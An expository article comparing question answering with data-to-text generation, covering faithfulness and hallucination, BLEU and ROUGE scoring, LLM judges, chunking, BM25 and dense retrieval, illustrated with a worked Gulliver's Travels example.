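# Answering factual questions by selecting knowledge and writing the answer, compared with writing text from given facts

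## What the two tasks ask of a system

Question answering and data-to-text generation are two tasks in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A question-answering system takes a question and returns an answer in ordinary prose. A data-to-text system takes a set of facts, usually from a table or database, such as a patient's record or experimental results, and returns prose that states them. A single language model can now do both tasks, but they differ in who chooses the facts. The user supplies them to a data-to-text system, whereas a question-answering system has to find them, often among millions of documents, and some of what it finds may be wrong.

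### Inputs, outputs and success

The input to data-to-text generation is a *fact set*, $F$. Researchers often write its members as *triples* of subject, relation and object, such as (Gulliver's Travels, author, Jonathan Swift). The output is a text that states every fact in $F$ and nothing else. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, argue that the input sets the task apart. A data-to-text system starts from data that is not language, whereas a summarisation program starts from existing text.

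When a system writes from given facts, its text must include them all accurately and add no others. The revision instructions in *XQDT* (2026), a method for checking such texts, state that the triples "are the only facts allowed in the output" and classify errors as missing, unsupported or inconsistent facts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses older terms: *intrinsic* hallucinations contradict the input, and *extrinsic* ones add to it. Its example of a contradiction is a win-loss record of "18-4" in a text whose source table lists five losses. A grader can catch that error by comparing the text with the table, without knowing anything about the team.

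In question answering, a system receives a question $q$ and a large collection $K$ of documents or facts. It must find a subset $S$ of $K$ that is sufficient to answer $q$ (*knowledge selection*), then write the answer from $S$ (*answer synthesis*). *Does Structure Matter?* (Djeddal, Gerald and colleagues, 2021) describes this as two models in sequence. A retrieval model returns a ranked list of documents for the query, and a generation model writes the answer from the query and that list. The answer succeeds if it is true and addresses every part of $q$.

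The two tasks have inputs of very different sizes. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave their data-to-text systems between one and nine triples at a time. For question answering, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Even a collection that large may not contain the answer. For example, it can't answer "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", one of the test questions Lewis and colleagues mention.

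Not every definition of question answering includes selecting knowledge. In *Neural Language Generation*, Gârbacea and Mei (2020) define the task as answering a question from a given context paragraph, either by copying part of it or by writing a new answer. Supplying the paragraph makes the task much closer to data-to-text generation, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how the same system would do with the whole of Wikipedia. Some data-to-text systems also select content. They start from a table too large to describe in full and first decide which entries to mention, a step that Djeddal and colleagues borrowed for planning long answers. But data-to-text systems choose only among entries that the user has supplied as correct.

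### One pool of facts, two texts

Take the question "Who wrote Gulliver's Travels, and where was he from?" and a pool of seven facts.

| Fact | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|
| (Gulliver's Travels, author, Jonathan Swift) | needed |
| (Jonathan Swift, place of birth, Dublin) | needed |
| (Gulliver's Travels, publication date, 28 October 1726) | irrelevant |
| (Gulliver's Travels, publisher, Benjamin Motte) | irrelevant |
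| (Gulliver's Travels miniseries, screenwriter, Simon Moore) | irrelevant: a television version from 1996 |
| (Lemuel Gulliver, place of birth, Nottinghamshire) | irrelevant: the hero of the book |
| (Jonathan Swift, residence, Moor Park) | outdated: Swift's home in England for much of the 1690s |

A data-to-text system given all seven triples should write something like this: "Jonathan Swift, a native of Dublin whose residence was Moor Park, wrote Gulliver's Travels, which Benjamin Motte published on 28 October 1726. Simon Moore wrote the screenplay of the Gulliver's Travels miniseries. Lemuel Gulliver came from Nottinghamshire." The text is clumsy, but it states every fact and adds none. Calling Gulliver the hero of the book or dating the miniseries to 1996 would be an error here because, although both claims are true, no triple contains them.

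A question-answering system should write: "Jonathan Swift, who came from Dublin." The other five facts have to go.

Some of the five could mislead a system. Simon Moore wrote a *Gulliver's Travels*, and a person with "Gulliver" in his name came from Nottinghamshire. The fact that gives Swift's birthplace, Dublin, does not mention the book. A system that ranked facts by the words they share with the question would put the publisher above the birthplace, because the question does not name Swift. The birthplace becomes easy to find only after the system has found the author. The example is therefore a small *multi-hop question*, one whose answer requires combining two or more facts.

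### How a model writes, and what a retriever adds

A language model is a program that estimates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. (Strictly it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it reaches a token that marks the end. Gârbacea and Mei give the general form:

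$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c)$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it, and $c$ is the input the system gives the model. This input is the fact set $F$ in data-to-text generation, and the question $q$ with the selected evidence $S$ in question answering. The model generates text the same way in both tasks. A likely continuation is often true, but only because of the text the model learned from and the material in $c$, since the formula has no term for truth.

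Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens of a very large body of text become more probable. As a by-product, the weights come to hold facts. After training on enough text about Swift, a model will treat "Swift" as the likely next token after "Gulliver's Travels, by Jonathan". What a model can state from its weights without looking anything up is called *parametric memory*. Lewis and colleagues gave BART, a model with 400 million weights, only the opening "The Sun", and it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. When a version of the model with access to Wikipedia wrote the same title, a particular passage influenced the first token but had little effect on the later ones, which suggests that the weights supplied the rest.

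This memory stops changing once training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that it can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested the effect of outdated memory using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of their open questions correctly. With a fixed set of search results, it answered 91.8% correctly, leaving out the cases where it declined to answer. The researchers picked these facts because memory would fail on them, so the gap would be smaller for a question about Swift.

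A *retriever* is the component that looks up passages. Lewis and colleagues used one that turned the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then returned the five or ten passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's. Other retrievers match words. In both cases, the system places the passages next to the question in the model's input, and the model writes the answer. This arrangement is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, and Tang and colleagues call it the default way to give a model knowledge that its weights do not hold. These retrievers score a passage by how close it is to the question, so a high score does not mean the passage is true.

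### What can be right or wrong about an answer

Several terms describe a good answer, and different papers distinguish them differently. A text is *faithful* if it conveys the information in its input without adding or changing anything. A claim is *supported* if it follows from the evidence or the source cited for it. An answer is *correct* if it is true and answers the question asked, and *complete* if it covers every part of that question. For a data-to-text system, completeness means covering every fact in $F$. An answer is *plausible* if a reader would accept it without checking it.

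"Follows from" can be read more or less strictly. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs graders to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and to reject it when in doubt. Suppose a system has the triple about Dublin and writes that Swift came from Ireland. This step requires one more fact, that Dublin is in Ireland. Most people would accept it as trivial, but a strict grader might not. Studies also differ on omissions. Kochelka and colleagues lower the faithfulness score of a text that drops a fact, whereas a grader who sees one sentence at a time, as in *Averaging Bias*, cannot notice that something is missing. It is clearer to treat omission as a separate fault and call a text that leaves out facts "incomplete".

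An answer can be faithful to its input and still be false. By one account, Jonathan Swift told the poet Alexander Pope that he came from Leicester. An old biographical entry, *Swift, Jonathan*, records a general belief that he was born in England, then corrects it from a note in Swift's own hand. If the retriever returns a page with the Leicester story and the system answers "Jonathan Swift, from Leicester," the answer is wrong even though the page supports it.

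An answer can also be true and supported by evidence but address a different question. "Simon Moore wrote the Gulliver's Travels miniseries" is an example, and it will pass a check of claims against evidence. For this reason, *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), a test of models that advise students, scores relevance to the question separately from support. A reply can also be on topic while half of it is speculation.

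An answer can also be true but unsupported. Suppose the retriever returns only the publisher and the publication date, and the model writes "Jonathan Swift, from Dublin" from its parametric memory. The answer is correct, but a reader who follows the citation will find neither Swift nor Dublin there. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. They count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy. It is an advantage in a quiz, but a defect for someone who has to trace each claim, because an invented answer would look the same. The test of student advice describes a mixed case, in which a model is asked which documents an applicant needs, lists the two in its references, and adds a third that sounds likely. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering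 agents for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately because a response may contain the expected answer alongside unsupported claims.

"Jonathan Swift wrote Gulliver's Travels" is true and supported, but it answers only half the question. A system can make this mistake even when retrieval is perfect. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a study of question answering over scientific documents, gives examples in which the retrieved evidence contained everything needed for the answer, but the models still left out requested information or reversed an association that was explicit in the evidence. The study concludes that an evaluation has to check the answer against the parts of the question as well as against the evidence.

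A plausible answer may still lack the other qualities. "Jonathan Swift, from Nottinghamshire" is wrong but plausible, because both names are in the pool, the wording is fluent, and an English county suits a famous writer of English prose. A reader with no reason to doubt it would accept it. Gârbacea and Mei describe the aim of text generation as realistic and plausible text that nobody can tell from human writing, and a model that has learned to predict such text will tend to produce it whether or not the facts are right. Scoring methods therefore need to compare the answer with something other than the reader's impression.

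### Facts by stipulation and facts by search

The deeper difference between the tasks is whether the system may dispute the facts. In data-to-text generation, the user stipulates that $F$ is true, and the system should accept it. Researchers use this to build tests. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) took real sets of linked facts and replaced the names, either with invented names or with real ones that made the statements false. In one altered set, a person born in 1975 takes part in a sporting event in 1970, and the system should report both facts as given.

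Kochelka and colleagues repeated the exercise with Czech and Slovak facts and nine newer models. Another language model rated each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its triples. The largest models averaged 4.94 on true facts and 4.92 on false ones, so whether the facts were true made almost no difference to their scores. In one exception, Llama 4 Scout was given a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 but wrote 1620, the real date. This is an error because the task requires the text to match the triple, but a reader who judged only by general knowledge would have marked it as right.

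Retrieved evidence has no such guarantee. On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna, with its own web search switched on, to check the claim that Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna ran one search of PayPal's own site, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the claim, citing an article there. The company is a very good source on this subject, and the reply agreed with the article, but the reply was wrong because the article was out of date.

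In practice, choosing good sources and reporting them faithfully are separate problems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the summaries that Google places above its search results. They split the summaries into 98,020 *atomic claims*, single statements that can be checked individually, and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of all claims conflicted with their sources. Another 7% had no counterpart in the text that the researchers could recover from the pages, though some of those may have had support that the crawler missed. These rates had little to do with the credibility of the cited sites, so better sites alone would not fix the summaries. The other 89% of claims had support but were not necessarily true. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also measures the suitability of a source and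 fidelity to it on separate scales, because a summary can cite the right page and still omit a crucial qualifier or reverse a finding.

The Battle of White Mountain shows how the two tasks differ when the input is wrong. Suppose a user asks when the battle took place, and the retriever returns a page that gives 2013. The user needs the correct date, 1620, so repeating the page's date would be a failure. Overriding the input from memory, which is an error in data-to-text generation, would have produced the right answer here, although the user should still get a source for it. But relying on memory is not a safe policy either. In the PayPal case, Luna's training data ended before Lores took over, so its memory was probably as outdated as the article. A question-answering system has to decide which of its sources to believe, and whoever grades it needs to know the facts as of the day of the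 question, since Luna's reply about Chriss would have been correct in January.

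## Writing text from a fixed set of facts

A data-to-text system may have to choose which facts to mention, their order and their wording, but it never has to choose between sources because the facts are given. Programmers used to write a separate component for each of these choices, and neural networks later merged the components into one.

### Choosing, ordering and wording

*Content selection* means choosing which entries of the input to mention. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) uses the example of writing a report on a basketball game from its box score, a table of every player's and team's statistics. The system has to pick the players worth mentioning, then the statistics worth giving for each. *Content planning* puts the chosen facts in order, and *surface realisation* turns them into sentences.

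Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, built a template program that separates these steps. It selects the result and the six players with the most points, always reports the teams before the players, and inserts the numbers into a ready-made sentence for each player. *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (2023) describes an even simpler program, which turns each triple into one sentence whose verb phrase comes from the relation. In a 2020 contest, its texts ranked below the top group for structure and fluency.

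The neural models that Wiseman and colleagues tested have no such components. One part of the network turns every entry of the box score into a vector. Another part writes the report one word at a time, and at each word it gives every entry a weight that determines how much the entry influences the choice. The model learns which entries to mention in training, from what reporters usually mention. It never produces a list of selected facts, so if a report leaves out the top scorer, an engineer cannot look up whether the model failed to select that entry or selected it and then failed to include it in the text. Current language models also combine selection and writing, but most need no training on the particular task. Instead, the user puts the facts and an instruction into the prompt.

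### Four steps towards answering a question

Public datasets differ in how much of the content the system has to select. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) ranks several of them by this, from WebNLG, where the input fully determines the content, to RotoWire (Wiseman and colleagues), where the choice is left entirely to the system. In *FeTaQA* (Lin, Nan and colleagues, 2021), the input also includes a question.

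| Dataset | Example input | What the system chooses | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | (Alan Bean, birth place, Wheeler, Texas) | order and wording | "Alan Bean is born in Wheeler, Texas." |
| ToTTo | a sprinter's table of results, with the cells for one championship highlighted | how to combine the highlighted cells | "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." |
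| RotoWire | a box score of 628 entries, such as 17 rebounds for Dwight Howard | which entries to report, and in what order | a report that opens with the Atlanta Hawks beating the Miami Heat 103–95 |
| FeTaQA | a table of ships attacked by a German submarine, and "How destructive is U-60?" | which cells answer the question | U-60 sank three ships, 7,561 tons in all, and damaged a fourth of 15,434 tons |

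WebNLG inputs contain up to seven triples. *Denoising Pre-Training and Data Augmentation Strategies for Enhanced RDF Verbalization with Transformers* (2020) states that the text should carry the same information as the triples. The triples come from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and some are wrong. One set about the astronaut Alan Bean names David Scott as the commander of Apollo 12. The commander was Pete Conrad, but the system should still write "Scott".

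The median table in ToTTo has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted three. They started from a sentence in Wikipedia, marked the cells that supported it, and cut whatever the table did not support. In Becker's case, they removed a clause about a German under-23 title. Highlighting shows which facts to use but not what to do with them. *HiTab* (2021), a dataset of more complex tables, points out that the same cells call for different texts depending on whether the writer adds, averages or counts them. It therefore proposes giving the system the operation as well as the cells.

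RotoWire gives the writer much more choice. The reports average 337 words, and two competent reporters would choose different entries from the same 628 entries. They would also include things that aren't in the box score. For example, the report on the Hawks game mentions that Atlanta was "in desperate need of a win".

FeTaQA is the closest of the four to question answering. Lin and colleagues built it from ToTTo by using ToTTo's sentences as answers and having annotators write a question for each, sometimes adjusting the sentence to fit. The same sentence can therefore be the right output for both tasks, but FeTaQA gives the system a question where ToTTo gives it highlighted cells. To answer the question about U-60, a system has to find the three ships listed as sunk, add 4,373, 1,787 and 1,401 tons, and leave out the *Volendam* because it was only damaged. Shi, Ng and colleagues (2022),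 in *Generation-Focused Table-Based Intermediate Pre-training for Free-Form Question Answering*, describe data-to-text generation as question answering with a hidden question, "What is the summary of the table?"

Lin and colleagues tried two systems on these questions. One was a pipeline in which one model picked cells and a second, trained for data-to-text generation, wrote a sentence from them. The other was a single model that read the question and the whole table. Five people rated 100 answers from each system and judged 85% of the pipeline's answers fluent but only 25% correct, compared with 95% and 55% for the single model. The cell-picking model returned about three cells per question, where annotators had marked a median of six. A later selector, in *Localize, Retrieve and Fuse* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), still found only 43% of the marked cells. The pipeline's second model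 was therefore often writing good sentences from incomplete facts. Missing cells may not fully explain the pipeline's errors, because Lin and colleagues suspected that turning cells into triples also lost the relations between them. These are old models, and their scores are weak evidence of how a current one would perform.

### Scores that count matching words

For years, researchers graded such texts mainly by comparing them with a *reference*, a text that a person had written for the same input. The best-known score is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed for machine translation. It counts *n-grams*, runs of $n$ consecutive words:

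$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The factor $B$ lowers the score when the output's length, $c$ words, is less than the reference's length, $r$ words. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

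ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, measures the share of the reference text that appears in the output. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Many papers report an average of this share and the share of the output that appears in the reference.

Take the ToTTo sentence about Becker as the reference, and suppose that a system gets the year wrong: "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1994 World Championships both individually and in the relay." It's an easy mistake to make, because the table also lists the World *Junior* Championships of 1994. Both sentences have 14 words, so $B$ is 1. The wrong year spoils one single word, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four:

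$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{13}{14}\cdot\frac{11}{13}\cdot\frac{9}{12}\cdot\frac{7}{11}\right)^{1/4} = 0.375^{1/4} \approx 0.78$$

A true sentence can do much worse.

| Output | True? | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriele Becker competed at the 1994 World Championships both individually and in the relay. | no | 78 | 85% |
| In 1995 Becker ran both the 100 m and the relay at the World Championships. | yes | 0 | 23% |

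The true sentence scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, where zeros are rare, but a sentence with the wrong year can still score higher than a correct one if its wording is closer to the reference.

Wiseman and colleagues saw the same thing in real systems. They trained a program to extract statements such as "Miami, 95 points" from a report and checked each one against the box score. For the template program, 99% of the statements matched and the BLEU score was 6.8, while for the best neural model 72% matched and the BLEU score was 14.5. In one of the neural model's reports, the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, but then the Rockets "were able to out-rebound the Rockets" and secured the victory in front of their own crowd. The check also misses errors in sentences that contain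 no statistics. Every report from the template program ends with one team due to play the Dallas Mavericks next and the other the Bulls, whatever the real schedule, and these sentences don't count against the 99%.

Newer work has found the same divergence. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Adding five sample descriptions to its prompt raised its BLEU on ToTTo from 11.3 to 22.0, but lowered an automatic estimate of how well the table supported the text from 0.78 to 0.52. The model seems to have learned from the samples how ToTTo sentences sound. *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation* (Haussmann, 2025) reports that BLEU's correlation with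 human ratings is below 0.16 on tables described in African languages. On tasks like this, BLEU can be low only because the system chose different words, and it can be high even when the text contains false statements, so a person or program has to check the text against the input to judge whether it is faithful.

### From frequent errors to rare ones

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, asked three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, to describe fresh records from public data services, which the models could not have seen in training. The texts were fluent, but when checked against the input, more than 80% contained at least one error of meaning, according to both human annotators and a judge model based on GPT-4. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, found that systems built from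 rules and templates still made the fewest errors of meaning overall. Neural systems that were not large language models were more fluent but made more of these errors, and large language models tended to add superfluous content.

Kochelka and colleagues published a much more favourable result in September 2026. They started from questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local subjects, which models are less likely to have memorised, and turned the answers into 1,023 sets of one to nine triples. For 912 of these sets, they also made a counterfactual version, with other real names, places or dates of the same type swapped in, and a fictional version with invented ones. Nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) wrote a text from each of the resulting 2,847 inputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The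 judge model Kimi K3 rated all 102,492 texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

The two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.97 in English and 4.85 in Upper Sorbian. The three small ones averaged 4.70 in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, where they often failed to produce a sentence in the language. Average faithfulness across all models and languages also fell with longer inputs, from 4.53 for a single triple to 4.36 for four or more, though gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.96.

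Kochelka and colleagues sorted the errors into six types. The percentages below show the share of all texts that Kimi marked as containing each type. They are ranges because the researchers counted separately for inputs that the writing model classified as factual, fictional or counterfactual.

| Error | Facts given | Text written | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, or triples copied unchanged | two triples about the Vysočina region, to be stated in English | a sentence in Czech | 0.6–0.8% | 21–35% |
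| Unsupported information (hallucination) | (Austria, short name, PIENAP) | a general description of Austria | 0.6–0.7% | 4–13% |
| Reversed relation | (Rákosníček, voiced by, Ferdinand d'Este) | "Ferdinand d'Este voiced by Rákosníček." | 0.4–0.8% | 3% |
| Missing fact | (National Theatre in Prague, foundation stone laid, 1 January 1868) | a sentence that gives the date but not the building | 0.3–0.5% | 7–10% |
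| Wrong relation | (Ľubomír Lisý, field, neurology) | a sentence calling Lisý a neurologist | 0.7–1.3% | 4–6% |
| Wrong entity | (Slovakia, number of ministries, 15) | "Slovenia has 15 ministries." | 0.6–0.7% | 2–5% |

The examples come from models of every size. The Czech sentence that leaves out the theatre came from a model with 122 billion weights. Some of the errors are debatable. "Neurologist" counts as an error because the triple gives only the field, and a person can work in neurology without being a physician, but most readers would accept the word.

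The 80% and under 1% figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Kasner and Dušek used raw records such as weather data as input, and counted a whole text as faulty if it had a single error. Kochelka and colleagues asked for only a sentence or two about a handful of triples. Still, the models have clearly improved. Qwen3.5 9B, not much bigger than the models of 2024, averaged 4.84 across all four languages.

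### How the judge changed the result

The counterfactual inputs tested whether models write less faithfully when the given facts contradict what they learned in training. On matched inputs, Kimi scored the texts from counterfactual triples 0.049 points lower than those from factual ones, about 1% of the scale. The models may not always have detected the falsehoods. When asked to label inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional, even the best model was right only 54% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. But the large models did about equally well whether they classified an input as true or counterfactual. Explicitly telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative made almost no difference. This result applies to restating facts, and models may treat contradictory evidence differently when they answer a question.

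With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the penalty for the same texts was 0.177 points, three to four times as large. A study that used only DeepSeek could have reported a clear finding that models resist false input. Comparing its scores with human ratings on a sample of 540 texts would not have revealed a serious problem, because DeepSeek came within one point of the human score 81% of the time. The problem appeared on 108 further texts that the researchers had not used to tune the judge's prompt, where DeepSeek gave the same score as the human 48% of the time, compared with 71% for Kimi.

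A judge can be roughly right on average and still score one experimental condition more harshly than another, which then looks like a property of the models being judged. Kimi has a mild version of the same bias. Its scores were higher than the human raters' by 0.35 points on factual inputs and by 0.16 on counterfactual ones. The gap between those two numbers is about four times the penalty found using Kimi's scores, so the penalty could come entirely from the judge.

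The low error rates also depend on the judge. Kimi marked 0.6–0.7% of the large models' texts as containing unsupported information, while DeepSeek marked 3–11%. Kimi marked three to four times as many omissions as DeepSeek in every language except Upper Sorbian. Kochelka and colleagues trust the judges' overall scores more than these labels. I take "under 1%" as good evidence that unsupported information is uncommon in large models' texts, but weak evidence of the exact rate.

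### When the text has to follow from the table

Almost everything in these triples can be restated without working anything out. Describing a table often requires comparing or counting, and models can get this wrong even when given all the right facts. The small models that Haussmann trained in 2025 had learned the usual wording of sentences about statistics but not when a number has increased, so they wrote phrases such as "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent".

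Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested this kind of inference with larger models. They generated 100 artificial tables of 15 rows each, on subjects such as health care and sport, and asked four models for 20 statements about each table, using words like "all", "no" and "most". An example is "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired." If $R$ is the set of rows for people over 70 and $S$ the set for people who are self-employed or retired, the statement is true when

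$$|R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}\,|R|$$

The model has to find the rows in $R$, count how many are also in $S$, and choose a word that fits the proportion. Each model also wrote a short program to check each of its statements against the table.

Nearly all the statements (96–100%) mentioned only things in the table, but fewer were true. The programs accepted 49% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, 71% from Llama 3.1 70B, 87% from GPT-OSS 20B and 94% from GPT-OSS 120B. When people checked the statements for 30 tables per model, the figures rose to 56%, 75%, 92% and 96.5%, because some of the programs had rejected true statements, for instance by treating "most" as "all".

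The best of the four, GPT-OSS 120B, is the same model that scored 4.96 for faithfulness when it only had to restate triples. Even at an accuracy of 96.5%, errors add up over a longer text. If each statement had an independent 3.5% chance of being false, about half of all lists of 20 would contain at least one false statement. The test was also lenient in letting the models choose what to say about each table. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, relied heavily on statements about "all" of the rows. If a user asks whether most people over 70 are retired, the model has to do that particular count.

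## Selecting the facts an answer needs

A question-answering system usually selects evidence by cutting the documents into short pieces, scoring each piece against the question, and passing the highest-ranked pieces to the language model. This works well when one piece holds the whole answer. When the answer depends on several facts from different places, the system often finds one and misses another, so the model writes from incomplete evidence.

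### Cutting documents into chunks

Engineers call the pieces of a split document *chunks*. The simplest method cuts every document into chunks of a fixed length, usually with some overlap. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, add sentences to a chunk until the next one would take it past 140 words, then start a new chunk with the last sentence of the old one.

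Suppose an article on Swift opens with "Jonathan Swift wrote Gulliver's Travels" and says three paragraphs later, "He was born in Dublin." If the article is split into chunks between these sentences, the second chunk has the birthplace but nothing that connects "he" with Swift. *Late chunking*, one of the remedies Tang and colleagues describe, runs the whole document through a neural network before dividing it, so the vector for the second chunk can reflect that the article is about Swift. Other methods cut at section headings or where the topic changes.

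*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods in six subject areas. Methods that followed the document's structure or adapted to its content often did better than fixed windows. Yang and Wu, however, got their best results from the plain 140-word rule, with a small neural model selecting sentences as the last step. They tested only 47 questions with ten candidate documents each, so a badly cut chunk probably had fewer others to outrank than it would in a large collection.

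### Ranking by shared words

BM25 is a formula for scoring a passage by the words it shares with a question. Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others developed it between the 1970s and the 1990s, and it is still a standard choice. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of how likely a document is to be relevant. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$:

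$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f}{f+k_1 m},\qquad m=1+b\left(\frac{|p|}{L}-1\right)$$

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}\right)$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ of the question, and $f$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the passage, so a word that does not occur adds nothing. IDF, the *inverse document frequency*, gives more weight to rare words. $N$ is the number of passages, and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. The constant $k_1$ limits the effect of repetition, since the fraction is 1 for a single occurrence in a passage of average length and never exceeds $k_1+1$. The factor $m$ adjusts for the passage's length, $|p|$ words, and the constant $b$ sets how much the score falls when a passage is longer than the average length, $L$. Yang and Wu use $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$.

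For example, suppose the passages are the seven facts about *Gulliver's Travels* and the question is "Who wrote Gulliver's Travels, and where was he from?" If the program ignores the possessive ending, the only words the question shares with any fact are "Gulliver", which occurs in five facts (IDF 0.37), and "Travels", which occurs in four (IDF 0.58).

| Fact | Words | BM25 score | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
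| (Gulliver's Travels, author, Jonathan Swift) | 5 | 1.01 | yes |
| (Gulliver's Travels, publisher, Benjamin Motte) | 5 | 1.01 | no |
| (Gulliver's Travels miniseries, screenwriter, Simon Moore) | 6 | 0.93 | no |
| (Gulliver's Travels, publication date, 28 October 1726) | 7 | 0.86 | no |
| (Lemuel Gulliver, place of birth, Nottinghamshire) | 6 | 0.37 | no |
| (Jonathan Swift, place of birth, Dublin) | 6 | 0 | yes |
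| (Jonathan Swift, residence, Moor Park) | 5 | 0 | no |

The publisher ties with the author because BM25 treats "wrote" and "author" as different words. Swift's birthplace scores zero, below the birthplace of a fictional character. If the system searches again with "Where was Jonathan Swift from?", the score for his birthplace, Dublin, rises to 1.62. The author fact and the outdated fact about his residence at Moor Park both score 1.75 because they are one word shorter. The top three would then include both needed facts, which is the appeal of searching repeatedly.

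### Ranking by meaning

*Dense retrieval*, the method that Lewis and colleagues used, compares vectors instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns the question into a vector $E(q)$, its *embedding*, and every passage into a vector $E(p)$. The score is their inner product:

$$s(q,p)=E(q)\cdot E(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}E_i(q)\,E_i(p)$$

Training adjusts the encoder's weights so that questions score higher with passages that answer them than with passages that don't. Some systems train the encoder together with the model that writes the answer. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so when a question arrives, it only has to encode the question and compare the result with those vectors.

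Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. The inner product is easier to follow with made-up vectors of two numbers, one for how much a text concerns the book and one for how much it concerns where somebody came from. The question might be (0.8, 0.6), the author fact (1, 0) and Swift's birthplace (0, 1). The two facts' inner products with the question are 0.8 and 0.6, so the birthplace no longer gets zero. But Lemuel Gulliver's birthplace, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.96 and comes first because it concerns both topics, even though it answers neither half of the question.

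Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on which groups of documents such a system can return. Suppose that for any $k$ of $n$ documents there should be some question that ranks exactly those $k$ on top, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the lowest of them and the best of the rest. With vectors of length 1, this requires

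$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to return any two of a million documents, 425 to return any 100, and 3,296 to return any 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale systems mostly use fewer than 1,000. The bound is therefore a serious problem for questions with hundreds of answers, but hardly for questions that need two or three facts.

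In practice, embeddings fail well before they reach the bound. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and asked 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right documents. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100, while BM25 found nearly all of them. The models also failed on a version with only 46 documents. Weller and colleagues showed that this version can fit into 12 dimensions, so the theorem can't explain that failure. When the researchers replaced the words in those 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39%.

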